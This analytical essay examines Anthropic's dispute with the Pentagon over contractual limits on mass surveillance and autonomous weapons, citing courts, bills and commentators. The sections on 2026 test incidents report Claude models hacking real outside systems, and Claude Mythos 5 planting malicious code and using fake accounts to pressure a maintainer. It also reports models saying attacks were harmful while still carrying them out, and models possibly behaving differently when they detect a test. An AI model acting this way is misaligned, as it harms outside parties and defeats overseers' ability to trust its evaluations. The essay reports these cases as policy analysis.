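A law has failed to catch up with a use if legislators wrote it without that use in mind and have not had a proper chance to consider the use since. A law permits a use on purpose if legislators knew about the use, could have restricted it and chose to allow it. In a third case, deadlock, legislators have considered restricting the use but cannot agree. To decide which case applies, one can check the public record for whether the use was possible when the law was written, whether anyone has since proposed restricting it, and what happened to any such proposal.

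| Use | Known when the rules were made? | What happened to proposals to restrict it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying Americans' records without a warrant | Yes, and debated since at least 2023 | The House passed a ban and the Senate did not | Deadlock |
| Profiling the population from those records with language models | Hardly | Slotkin introduced a ban in March 2026, and it has not become law | Lag |
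| Fully autonomous weapons | Yes, the directive was written for autonomous weapons | A Senate committee proposed to regulate them, and the talks in Geneva are still at the drafting stage | Permission on purpose, by the Pentagon |

The slow-law argument works best for the second row, which is also close to the subject of Anthropic's surveillance limit. In the first row, a private limit on using purchased data doesn't overrule Congress, because Congress hasn't made a decision. But the developer can't claim to be anticipating one either. It has taken a side in an open political dispute. It may do so, but it needs another justification, such as not wanting to be complicit.

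The third row is the weakest for Anthropic. The Pentagon considered autonomous weapons in both 2012 and 2023, and it chose an approval process over a ban. It is fair to object that the Pentagon wants to use these weapons, so its permission should count for less than a vote in Congress, and that the 2023 revision was not written with today's language models in mind. But when senators took up the subject in June 2026, they were not inclined to prohibit such weapons either. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons therefore has to depend mainly on its claim that the models are unreliable.

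A weakness of the test is that deadlock can last for decades and eventually start to look like consent. But in the American system, a reform can have majority support in one chamber and still fail, so the absence of a law is poor evidence that most legislators approve of a practice. A recorded vote to allow it would be much better evidence.

### Should a company judge which laws are out of date?

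Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects to a company "elected by nobody" dictating how the government defends its citizens. She calls Anthropic's talk of mass surveillance misleading because, she says, the Pentagon directs its intelligence work at foreign adversaries and operates under laws and oversight. She compares Anthropic to a firm that makes a part for the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how the aircraft is used in war.

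One problem with the slow-law argument is that a company has to judge what legislators would do if they had the time. It has no special skill at this and is likely to conclude that they would agree with it. Amodei's statement, for example, described a long political fight as a delay. A company can reduce the problem by relying on the public record, as the test does, and by saying openly when the record shows deadlock. Zegart's point about the Pentagon's foreign focus is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the purchased datasets include data on Americans and the rules allow the department to buy such data.

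If a company refuses to let its model profile the population from purchased data, and legislators would have allowed it, the agency can still buy the data, study named suspects and use older software. If the company sets no limit, and legislators would have banned the profiling, the agency may spend years building profiles of millions of people, and nobody can make officials forget what they have read. The second mistake is harder to undo, which supports the fourth premise in the surveillance case. The balance is less clear with weapons, because an army that lacks a weapon in a war may suffer losses that are just as irreversible.

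### Whether private limits take the pressure off Congress

Legislators may feel less need to act if companies seem to have solved the problem. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford and another contributor to *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?*, observes that companies' own choices keep language models from being used for profiling and surveillance. She asks whether society is content to leave that discretion to them. A voter who believes the big developers have ruled out mass surveillance has little reason to write to a senator about it.

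Events in 2026 suggest the opposite, at least for limits that lead to a public fight. Slotkin introduced her bill on 17 March, less than three weeks after Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic, and several other senators followed by June. But Anthropic's two limits were much older, so the quarrel over them, rather than the limits themselves, seems to have attracted attention in Congress. A limit the government had quietly accepted might have had no such effect.

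Weak limits are more likely to do harm than strong ones. Several companies have accepted the Pentagon's view that existing law already prevents mass surveillance, and some, including OpenAI, say that their contracts ban it. If those contracts don't cover purchased data, people may feel protected from surveillance that is still going on. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concludes that no contract was going to prevent the government from misusing AI, and that Congress needs to set rules for all government use of AI, whichever company's model is used. A developer that relies on the slow-law argument should agree, say what its limit does not cover, and support legislation even when that would take the decision away from the developer.

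### When a stopgap should end

Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons was provisional, but its exception for mass domestic surveillance was not. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would apply equally if Congress voted to allow it. The appeal to slow law was therefore only part of his case. If Congress let the Pentagon profile Americans from purchased data, Anthropic could no longer say that the law had not caught up, but it could still refuse on grounds of conscience.

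A stopgap limit should naturally end when the legislature decides the question, whichever way it goes. But deadlock could postpone that decision indefinitely, so the developer also needs a fixed date to review the limit and publish its reasons for keeping or dropping it. A year would be a reasonable interval, and the Pentagon must now review Directive 3000.09 every year. Letting the limit expire automatically would be riskier, because an army could wait for the date to pass, and the history of Section 702 shows that an expiry date can force Congress to vote without settling the underlying question.

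### Bills that resemble Anthropic's limits

Defenders of private limits also reply that a limit can show legislators what a rule might look like. A company tries out the wording, and its customers find out whether they can work with it. Anthropic could point out that the government used Claude for well over a year with both exceptions in place. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of its models.

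Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is the closest match. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States unless it can state a legal reason specific to them. The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover purchased records, the gap that Amodei described. The bill would not stop the Pentagon from buying the data, only from using AI to monitor the whole population with it. It would also protect everyone in the country, whereas Anthropic's limit applied to Americans.

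| | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans | No fully autonomous weapons for now | Not covered |
| Slotkin's bill | No AI profiling of people in the US without an individual legal basis | No lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision, unless the Secretary grants a waiver | No launch or detonation by AI |
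| Senate committee's defence bill | Less specific than other Democratic proposals | Human supervision and a way to intervene or shut the system down | No decision by AI to launch or detonate |

Slotkin's surveillance clause is the only one that looks like a limit of Anthropic's turned into law, and the evidence for that is only its timing and subject. Slotkin is not known to have said that it came from Anthropic. Her weapons clause borrows the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's directive, and members of both parties had already sought a ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023.

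Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill went further than Slotkin's in some respects, and would have prohibited AI in nuclear targeting as well as in launches. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the most important bill. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons' office summarises it as directing the Pentagon to make the fullest practicable use of AI while keeping operators able to monitor a system, notice unintended behaviour and switch it off. The bill also prohibits using military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States.

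Slotkin had expected the main text of the Senate's annual defence bill to include her own limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the version the Armed Services Committee approved in June largely follows Coons and Reed instead. That version would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, require records of how a weapon selected its targets and set up a register of failures and near misses. It would also require weapons to allow for human supervision and intervention, which would rule out some of what Anthropic refused to supply. But the committee endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them.

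The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon, which would update its own directive. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and none of the proposed limits on military AI had become law.

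Developers could also borrow standards from the bills. Slotkin's proposal would let the Secretary of Defense waive the weapons limit for a particular system for up to a year at a time. The Secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely to act against the commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job. Anthropic said only that the models were "not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic adopted a standard like Slotkin's, the Pentagon would know what a model had to achieve before the company lifted its ban.

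## The argument from developers' knowledge of their models

To compare an autonomous weapon with trained operators, as Slotkin's waiver requires, somebody has to test it. If the weapon runs on a language model, the company that built the model seems an obvious choice. Anthropic went further and treated its knowledge of Claude as a reason to set the limit itself. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A developer knows more than the state about how its model fails.
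2. How a model fails bears on whether a military use of it is safe.
3. The developer cannot hand over what it knows fully, or in time.
4. So the developer should set the limit.

Few people would dispute the second statement. But even if the first three are all true, the conclusion follows only if whoever knows most about a danger should decide whether to accept it. Structural engineers know more about a bridge than the mayor does, but they don't decide whether the town needs one. They do advise on how much weight it can carry, and a mayor would be reckless to ignore that advice.

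### What training and testing teach a developer

A developer chooses the training data and methods, works with unreleased early versions, and can retrain a model to see whether a fault disappears. An outside tester usually gets only the finished product. The developer is therefore more likely to know whether a strange answer is rare or part of a pattern that several rounds of training failed to remove.

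Amodei appealed to this kind of knowledge in his emails to Michael, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. On 15 January 2026 he explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail and wrote that they came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave—their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" (edge cases are unusual situations at the limit of what the designers planned for). He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in its own operations. Anthropic held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be.

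In his public statement six weeks later, Amodei claimed more broadly that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's inside knowledge supports this claim less well, because the company can speak with some authority about Claude, which it trained, but observes OpenAI's and Google's models from outside, much as the Pentagon does.

Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, give technical reasons to think the broader claim was right. They argue that language models do poorly on tasks their training data doesn't cover, and that no fixed dataset can capture a battlefield, where conditions keep changing. This is worse when the enemy doesn't wear uniforms, because the weapon has to infer from a person's conduct whether they are a fighter. It is also mathematically unavoidable that the models produce some false output, and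 a small number of corrupted training samples can "poison" a model of any size.

These are good reasons to expect errors, but they don't show how many there would be, and soldiers make errors too. Models have also become much better at unfamiliar problems since early 2026. In most of that work, though, somebody can check the answer before relying on it, while a fully autonomous weapon by definition acts without that check.

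### How reliable is reliable enough?

Neither Amodei's statement nor the passages the court quotes from the emails include an error rate. There are no public error rates for comparable military systems either. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, notes that the public has seen no evaluations of Lavender and Gospel, two systems that selected targets in Gaza. For language models, the closest measurements are of the advice they give. Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their recommendations when asked the same question about a crisis again, which is worrying for a system that would act on its first answer. But recommending a policy is a different task from identifying a target. Anyone who accepts Amodei's claim about weapons is relying mainly on tests that Anthropic has not published.

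A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates why he drew the line at full autonomy. Suppose a weapon's model makes 100 targeting decisions on a mission, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance of a mission without a mistake is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A human supervisor raises that chance by catching some of the mistakes.

| Mistakes the supervisor catches | Mistakes left per decision | Chance of 100 decisions without a mistake |
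|---|---|---|
| None (fully autonomous) | 1% | 37% |
| One in ten | 0.9% | 40% |
| Eight in ten | 0.2% | 82% |

Supervisors make a great difference if they are attentive, but almost none otherwise. Dorsey and colleagues think that many would be closer to inattentive, because research on autonomous weapons suggests that people exercise less moral judgement when a machine appears to know more than they do. They conclude that language models should be "nowhere near a targeting decision loop" for the foreseeable future, even with a person in it. They also mention a press report that Claude had a role in the American strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after Hegseth's deadline.

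If the objection to autonomous weapons is that the model makes mistakes, nearly the same objection applies to a system that presents a tired officer with a target every few seconds. Awkwardly for Anthropic, its exception doesn't cover such a system. A limit based on the evidence about reliability would also set a minimum for how much time and information the officer must have.

Showing that a model is good enough is harder than showing that it falls short. To be 95 per cent confident that a model errs in fewer than one decision in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 error-free trials, because a model that errs exactly that often still has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. The same assurance for each of 20 combinations of terrain, weather and enemy tactics would require about 60,000 trials.

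### What the developer cannot see

Anthropic knows little about how the Pentagon uses Claude, because it cannot read the department's prompts and has no role in deployment after providing the model to the department or a main contractor.

The district court also recorded that the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude run security tests and independent evaluations before approving a new model for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, although it responds to feedback and requests. Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business and so has an interest in the case. However, the government did not rebut the declaration, and it relied on his description of the testing in its own argument.

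Michael had warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. According to the court's account, a deployed model cannot change on its own, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software but has to train a new model that replaces it completely. The Pentagon can therefore test exactly the version it will use. But a finding about one version's reliability may not hold for the next, whether the finding is Anthropic's or the Pentagon's. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, on 7 April, less than six weeks after Amodei's statement.

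How often a weapon makes mistakes depends both on the model and on where the army uses it. Suppose a model misidentifies 0.1 per cent of vehicles in clear daylight and 5 per cent in smoke:

chance of a mistake = (0.1% × share of clear conditions) + (5% × share of smoke)

If a tenth of the vehicles are in smoke, the model makes a mistake with 0.59 per cent of all the vehicles. If half are, it makes a mistake with 2.55 per cent. The developer may know the error rates with and without smoke from its tests, but the army knows much better how much smoke to expect, so neither can work out the risk alone. An enemy who learns of the weakness will also make more smoke.

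The developer also cannot judge how bad the alternatives are. If the only other option is a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle, or losing a ship to incoming missiles, a commander might sensibly accept a model with a poor record. So although Anthropic's claim to know the model better is believable, it could not credibly claim to know that a given mission would go better without the model.

### Handing the knowledge over

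Anyone who has the model can experiment on it and learn part of what the developer knows. Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model and what problems they found. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* advises lawyers to read the methods closely, because the tests often take place offline and may leave out other layers of the safety system. A card that describes the model accurately can therefore still mislead readers about the product. It is even less likely to describe how the model behaves after a contractor connects it to a drone.

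Staff who trained a model also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which late fixes they don't fully trust. Working together is probably the best way to share that knowledge. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to do research with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer weakens the third premise, since Anthropic evidently thought it could share much of what mattered. But because the Pentagon did not accept, it has less reason to complain that Anthropic kept its knowledge to itself.

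Time is another obstacle. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December 2025 Michael put to Amodei a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. This was probably the conversation Michael later cited in court as evidence that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception.

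Whatever Amodei said, the case is a fair test of the argument. An engineer who received such a call would have minutes to decide, could not see the model's inputs, and could not alter the model. The engineer would also know no more about the model in general than a week earlier. So when time is short, the developer's knowledge is useful only if the developer has already turned it into advice or a limit, which counts strongly against case-by-case approval.

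### The test incidents of 2026

Incidents in the summer of 2026 revealed serious gaps in developers' understanding of their own models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Models from other companies did similar things, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and a report in The Indian Express about Google's Gemini.

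The incidents support Amodei's view that the models were too unreliable to arm. A model controlling a weapon has to distinguish an exercise from a war and a real person from a dummy, but these models kept treating real systems as practice targets. They were also newer than the models he had written about, so greater ability had not made them cautious enough. The evidence is indirect, because none of the tests involved weapons and the models had received false information about where they were. But armies often receive false information too, and a soldier who noticed signs of real civilians on a practice range would be expected to stop.

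Anthropic failed to notice that its tests were connected to the outside world, and it learned how its models would behave there only after they had acted. A company in that position should be modest about any assurance that a model is safe. Its judgement that a model is unsafe is less affected, because not knowing how a system will behave is a reason to keep it away from weapons.

Anthropic's commercial interests also make its judgment more credible. It risked a contract worth up to $200 million by declaring Claude unfit, so it had less motive to exaggerate than a developer that declares its model fit for a lucrative use. It still had some motive, since a reputation for caution helps it attract customers and staff. The AI Now Institute sees a conflict of interest whenever only the providers know the results of evaluations. It adds that corporate secrecy hides how the company built the system,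 and military classification further hides how the army used it.

### A state body investigates

In July, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

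The institute then replayed the scenario with changes and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful, so an official who had only interviewed the model would often have been falsely reassured.

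The first premise implies that a developer should understand failures like this gap between a model's answers and its actions better than a state does. Yet a state institute measured the gap without having trained the model. The institute had switched internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe the ordinary product, but they show that a government with skilled staff and enough access can investigate for itself. Developers can help by giving governments versions of the model that ordinary customers never get.

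The Pentagon's own testers might not have found the same thing. The institute specialises in this work, and it looked into the behaviour so closely because something had already gone wrong. Under Hegseth's strategy, new models were meant to be in service within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find a fault that appears only when a model has a task, an obstacle and a way round it. The first premise is therefore true of many buyers much of the time, but states could make it less true by spending money on testing.

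The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often mentioned being in a test. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Developers face the same problem in their own tests. They may have more ways to address it, since they can study a model's internal workings and compare versions from different stages of training, but nobody can yet be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will also do so in a war.

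### Why the Pentagon distrusted the better-informed party

A buyer who knows less than the seller has reason to listen to the seller but also to be suspicious, as Michael was. On a podcast reported by Semafor, he said he did not want the defence contractor Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons, because Anthropic's people were "so wedded to their own policy preferences" that he could not trust the output. He did not object to Boeing using it for commercial jets. This makes sense only if he feared a bias against weapons in particular, since he would also have objected to Boeing's use if he thought Claude designed aircraft badly in general.

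Sharon Swingle of the Justice Department made a similar point at a hearing in May, raising the possibility of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lawfare described the concern as undisclosed guardrails that apply Anthropic's private morality and could endanger troops and civilians.

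The two courts seem to disagree about whether Claude contained built-in restrictions. The district court called Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon purely contractual. The appeals court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once blocked government users' requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both statements can be true. The district court was describing the usage policy, which nothing in the software enforces. But Anthropic also trains its models to decline some requests, and that training can remain in a government version. The refusals the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered in 2025 came from the ordinary commercial model.

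Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, took up Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Like Amodei's fear that Claude would attack the wrong people, this is a worry about reliability. A model that might fail in either way is a poor choice for an unsupervised weapon.

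At the May hearing, Katsas also said that the model was unpredictable, and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that this is true of AI models generally. In the California case, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability is a good reason to keep Claude off ordinary military computers, it is a better reason to keep every such model out of fully autonomous weapons. That conclusion is hard to avoid, although the judges did not have to draw it because they were deciding what the law allowed the Pentagon to do.

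The remaining issue was trust, and Michael was not a neutral judge of it. He wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating with the company. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reported that, according to financial disclosures, he had held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI. His memorandum contained no test results showing a hidden restriction. Still, his concern about hidden restrictions is reasonable in principle. A developer that asks the state to rely on its superior knowledge should address this concern by listing every kind of military task it has trained the model to refuse, because refusals known only to the developer would endanger the people who depend on the model.

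### Warnings, fitness and prohibitions

Developers can act on what they know in several ways, which leave the customer more or less freedom. A warning describes a danger and leaves the decision to the customer. A statement of fitness specifies the tasks and conditions for which the developer has shown that the product works. A prohibition forbids a use, whatever the customer thinks of the risk.

Aircraft manuals contain all three. Many small aircraft have a rule against flying into known icing because nobody has shown, to the required standard, that the aircraft can cope, not because ice will certainly bring it down. The manufacturer runs the tests and proposes the limits, a regulator approves them, and the law then requires pilots to comply except in emergencies. Armed forces generally certify their own aircraft, using the manufacturer's data, and can authorise flights outside the normal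 limits.

| | Small aircraft | Language model in a weapon | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Ice may build up on the wings | The model may mistake civilians for fighters | That the failure can happen |
| Statement of fitness | Approved for flight in cloud but not in ice | Tested against missiles over open sea but not against people in towns | How often it fails, and in which conditions |
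| Prohibition | No flight into known icing | No use without a human decision | That the risk is unacceptable, whatever the mission |

A developer that knows its model better than the customer does clearly has reason to warn the customer about faults. Keeping quiet about a known fault would be wrong even if the customer had not asked, and the developer does not have to be certain of the fault or have measured it precisely. A warning also shifts some responsibility to the customer. Business Law Today observes that companies that build a model into their products may have to consider the risks its developer disclosed, and at least morally, the same should apply to an army.

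A developer's knowledge of its model supports a statement about the model's fitness almost as well, but the developer has to do more work. According to the AI Now Institute, a system is fit for use if it meets defined measures and thresholds, which can be assessed only for a particular use and setting. "Not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons doesn't meet that standard, because it gives no threshold and covers everything from a ship's missile defence to a drone hunting one man in a city. The aviation comparison does help Anthropic on the burden of proof, however. A manufacturer can decline to approve its aircraft for ice without proving that it would crash. Similarly, Anthropic didn't have to prove that Claude would kill the wrong people, because it was enough that nobody had shown it wouldn't.

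More precise limits might have been easier to negotiate. According to The Next Web, Michael told Amodei that the guardrails were "just not workable" and that the Pentagon drew no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. But a statement of fitness doesn't need that distinction, because it can be based on the task and the surroundings, which armies consider whenever they decide where a weapon may be used.

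To prohibit a use, a developer must know its model and also judge that no mission could justify the risk. That judgment depends on facts about the mission that the developer doesn't have. Even in aviation, the regulator's approval makes the icing rule binding, not the manufacturer's expertise. The wording of Anthropic's usage policy blurs the difference between finding a model unfit for a use and banning that use, since it forbids certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

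A developer can still defend the ban, but it needs a premise beyond its own knowledge, such as that the people most at risk from a faulty weapon have not agreed to that risk. Similarly, a garage that knows a car's brakes are failing should not hand it over for a drive through town even if the driver accepts the risk, because the pedestrians have not. This premise brings back the argument from complicity, and the developer's knowledge strengthens it, because a supplier that knows of a fault cannot later plead ignorance.

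Military AI also has no independent equivalent of the aviation regulator. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to review whether new weapons are legal. Dorsey and colleagues report that only some states carry out such reviews, and that these vary greatly in rigour and openness. The United States never ratified that treaty. The Pentagon does its own legal reviews, so in practice it approves the weapons it buys and uses. Dorsey and colleagues hold that a company's guardrails cannot replace a state's review but can add a layer of precaution before it. A contractual ban makes sense as such a layer. The case for it would weaken if an independent body with access to the model began to test military systems and publish what findings it could.

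The ban may also have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. On the day Amodei refused, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. If so, the two sides agreed for the moment about what Claude should not do but disagreed about whether a supplier could write it into a contract. But the department might later want such weapons, and the terms Anthropic was being asked to accept would still apply then.

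### Uses that are reliable but wrong

Knowledge of how a model fails does not settle which uses are acceptable when the model works perfectly. Similarly, an aircraft manual limits speed, weight and weather, but does not specify which towns the aircraft may bomb. An engineer may be the best person to ask whether a system can find every member of a religious minority from their phone records, but has no special standing on whether anyone should use it to do so.

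Anthropic offered a technical reason for its surveillance exception, in addition to the argument that law is slow. According to the district court, Anthropic believed that using Claude for surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This is a claim about a fault in the model, which the company was well placed to make. But a better model would collect exactly what the user intended, which would remove this objection while making the surveillance more effective and more dangerous to political freedom.

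The company evidently had mixed motives. It also said that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A developer may have both kinds of reason, but it should say which limits rest on reliability and which on values, because the Pentagon can use test results to answer only the claims about reliability.

Dorsey and colleagues criticise Anthropic for resting its case against autonomous weapons mainly on the technology's present shortcomings, which would allow the weapons to be used once the technology improves. They think this distracts from harder questions about letting machines choose human targets at all. The reliability argument will be too weak for anyone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

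Better accuracy alone would not meet Amodei's conditions for fully autonomous weapons, because he wrote that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". But those safeguards depend largely on how the armed forces train, command and discipline their people, which the Pentagon knows more about than Anthropic does.

The argument could eventually count against a developer's own restrictions. If tests showed that a model made fewer mistakes than soldiers in a particular kind of fighting, its developer would be among the first to know, and the concern for civilians and troops that had justified the restriction would become a reason to lift it.

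## The objection that elected governments should decide

Critics of Anthropic argue that the government should make decisions about military AI, however well a private developer understands its model. Voters did not choose the developer's executives and cannot remove them, yet a limit in its contracts can affect how a country fights a war. In the critics' view, a company that dislikes the law may campaign to change it but should not write its own preferences into a contract with the army.

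Palmer Luckey put this objection most forcefully. He founded Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, so he gains if the Pentagon prefers suppliers that set no conditions. Wiblin (2026), who rejects the argument, gives a fair account of it. Luckey points out that even a term hardly anyone would oppose, "you cannot target innocent civilians", requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A lorry driver who delivers shells to the front might be a civilian, and so might a programmer who improves enemy drones from home. If an air force bombs a command post while families are asleep upstairs, people will disagree about whether it targeted the families.

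The argument runs as follows:

1. Any limit on the use of force contains words that somebody has to interpret.
2. Whoever has the last word on their meaning decides which attacks go ahead.
3. Deciding which attacks go ahead is making military policy.
4. In a democracy, only people who answer to the voters should make military policy.

The objection implies that a company should not have the last word, even on a rule that everyone supports. Palmer Luckey said in an interview that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond the law wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

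### Who has the last word

The second step assumes that a company which writes a limit also controls its meaning. Under an ordinary contract, a court makes the final decision about what the terms mean, and until it rules, each side acts on its own reading. Pentagon officers would have been the first to apply Anthropic's terms, because they ran Claude on their own networks and the company could not see their prompts. Anthropic could have complained, sued or ended the contract afterwards, but Wiblin notes that the contract did not let it suddenly end the military's access.

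Anthropic also offered to put this in writing. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a commentary on the lawsuit, quotes a clause from the sworn statement of Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy. In the clause, Anthropic disclaimed "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". This would not have settled everything, since an operation can be lawful and still break a contract, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that the company wanted a say over individual attacks.

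The Pentagon's preferred wording needs interpretation too. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, told the EconTalk podcast that "all lawful use" is an abnormal term in defence contracts and leaves open who decides what is lawful (transcript published by Hoover Institution, 2026). In practice, he said, the administration would decide until a court stopped it. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), a law professor's blog post, argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful and that autonomous weapons would probably break international law at present because they would do so little to spare civilians. On that reading, "any lawful purpose" already excluded both uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out. But Amodei, who also opposed the Pentagon's position, had told Michael that American law does permit domestic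 surveillance, according to emails described by The Next Web.

Vagueness is therefore a poor reason to prefer "lawful" to a specific ban. Luckey could answer that government lawyers, unlike Anthropic's, at least work for an elected president. That is a serious answer, but it depends entirely on the fourth step.

Luckey seems less opposed to limits than his principle implies. He said in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that a more tactful negotiator could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies". If so, a contract with such limits would be compatible with democracy, as long as the chain of command stayed responsible for the use of force.

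### What a state's legitimacy covers

*Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's magazine, The Strategist, defends the fourth step more fully. It argues that a state exists to serve all its people and, if it is democratic, answers to them, while a company exists mainly to sell products and reward investors. On this view, a company may behave responsibly but can't have the same legitimacy. Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, makes a similar point in an opinion article for The Irish Times, although he wants a United Nations agency to regulate AI rather than any one government.

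The Strategist calls the Pentagon's position defensible only for AI at its present level, and for uses where the military is accountable to civilian democratic oversight. It expects that as AI spreads through security and civil life, governments will have to become more than customers and occasional regulators. This is an argument for more public control over AI companies, but it gives limited support to a defence secretary who wants fewer conditions on his own department.

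A legitimate government has the right to decide what its army does, but it does not necessarily have a right to any particular company's help. A democracy can compel help, for example by drafting soldiers or requisitioning ships, but it normally does so through a law that sets out who must serve and on what terms. Hegseth threatened to use such a law, the Defense Production Act, and legal experts disagreed about whether it applied. If Congress had clearly required AI developers to supply the military for every lawful purpose, Anthropic would have defied elected lawmakers by refusing, but no law obliged it to sign the contract it turned down.

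Under Luckey's principle, a company must make any sale the government has not prohibited. He applied it to whom companies "work with and not", as well as to how customers use their products. Taken literally, it implies that Anthropic was wrong to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party before any law required it to, though few of the company's critics would call that an attack on democracy. The principle is more plausible if it covers only a company's dealings with its own elected government. But its defenders must then explain why a company may not refuse that one customer, and the most likely reason is that national defence depends on the sale.

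### Ball's view: reject the terms, spare the company

Ball agrees with much of the objection but not with what the government did about it. He told Ezra Klein, in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), that political leaders and the Pentagon, not Amodei, should decide when autonomous weapons are ready.

*Clawed*, Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional, distinguishes technical limits in military contracts from policy limits. Suppliers set many technical limits. A telecommunications company may exclude certain countries, and an aircraft maker may certify a jet only for certain conditions. If a manufacturer warns that flying above a given altitude voids the warranty, the air force can still choose to fly higher, but a contract that forbids it leaves that choice with the manufacturer. Ball thinks that armies should probably not accept policy limits and that companies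 should not propose them.

Ball also denies that Anthropic did anything outrageous. The Biden administration agreed to both limits, and the Trump administration accepted them again when it expanded the contract in July 2025. No law separates technical from policy limits, and Ball doubts that anyone could write one that did so reliably. The ban on autonomous weapons, for example, is hard to classify because Amodei expressed it as a prohibition but made it for a technical reason, since he thought the models were too unreliable.

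A developer could meet Ball's objection by replacing its ban with a statement of which uses its model is fit for, which would leave the decision with the government. This would satisfy a company concerned only about reliability, but not one that wants to avoid complicity in deaths, because a manufacturer that foresees a fatal misuse of its product is still complicit if all it does is void the warranty.

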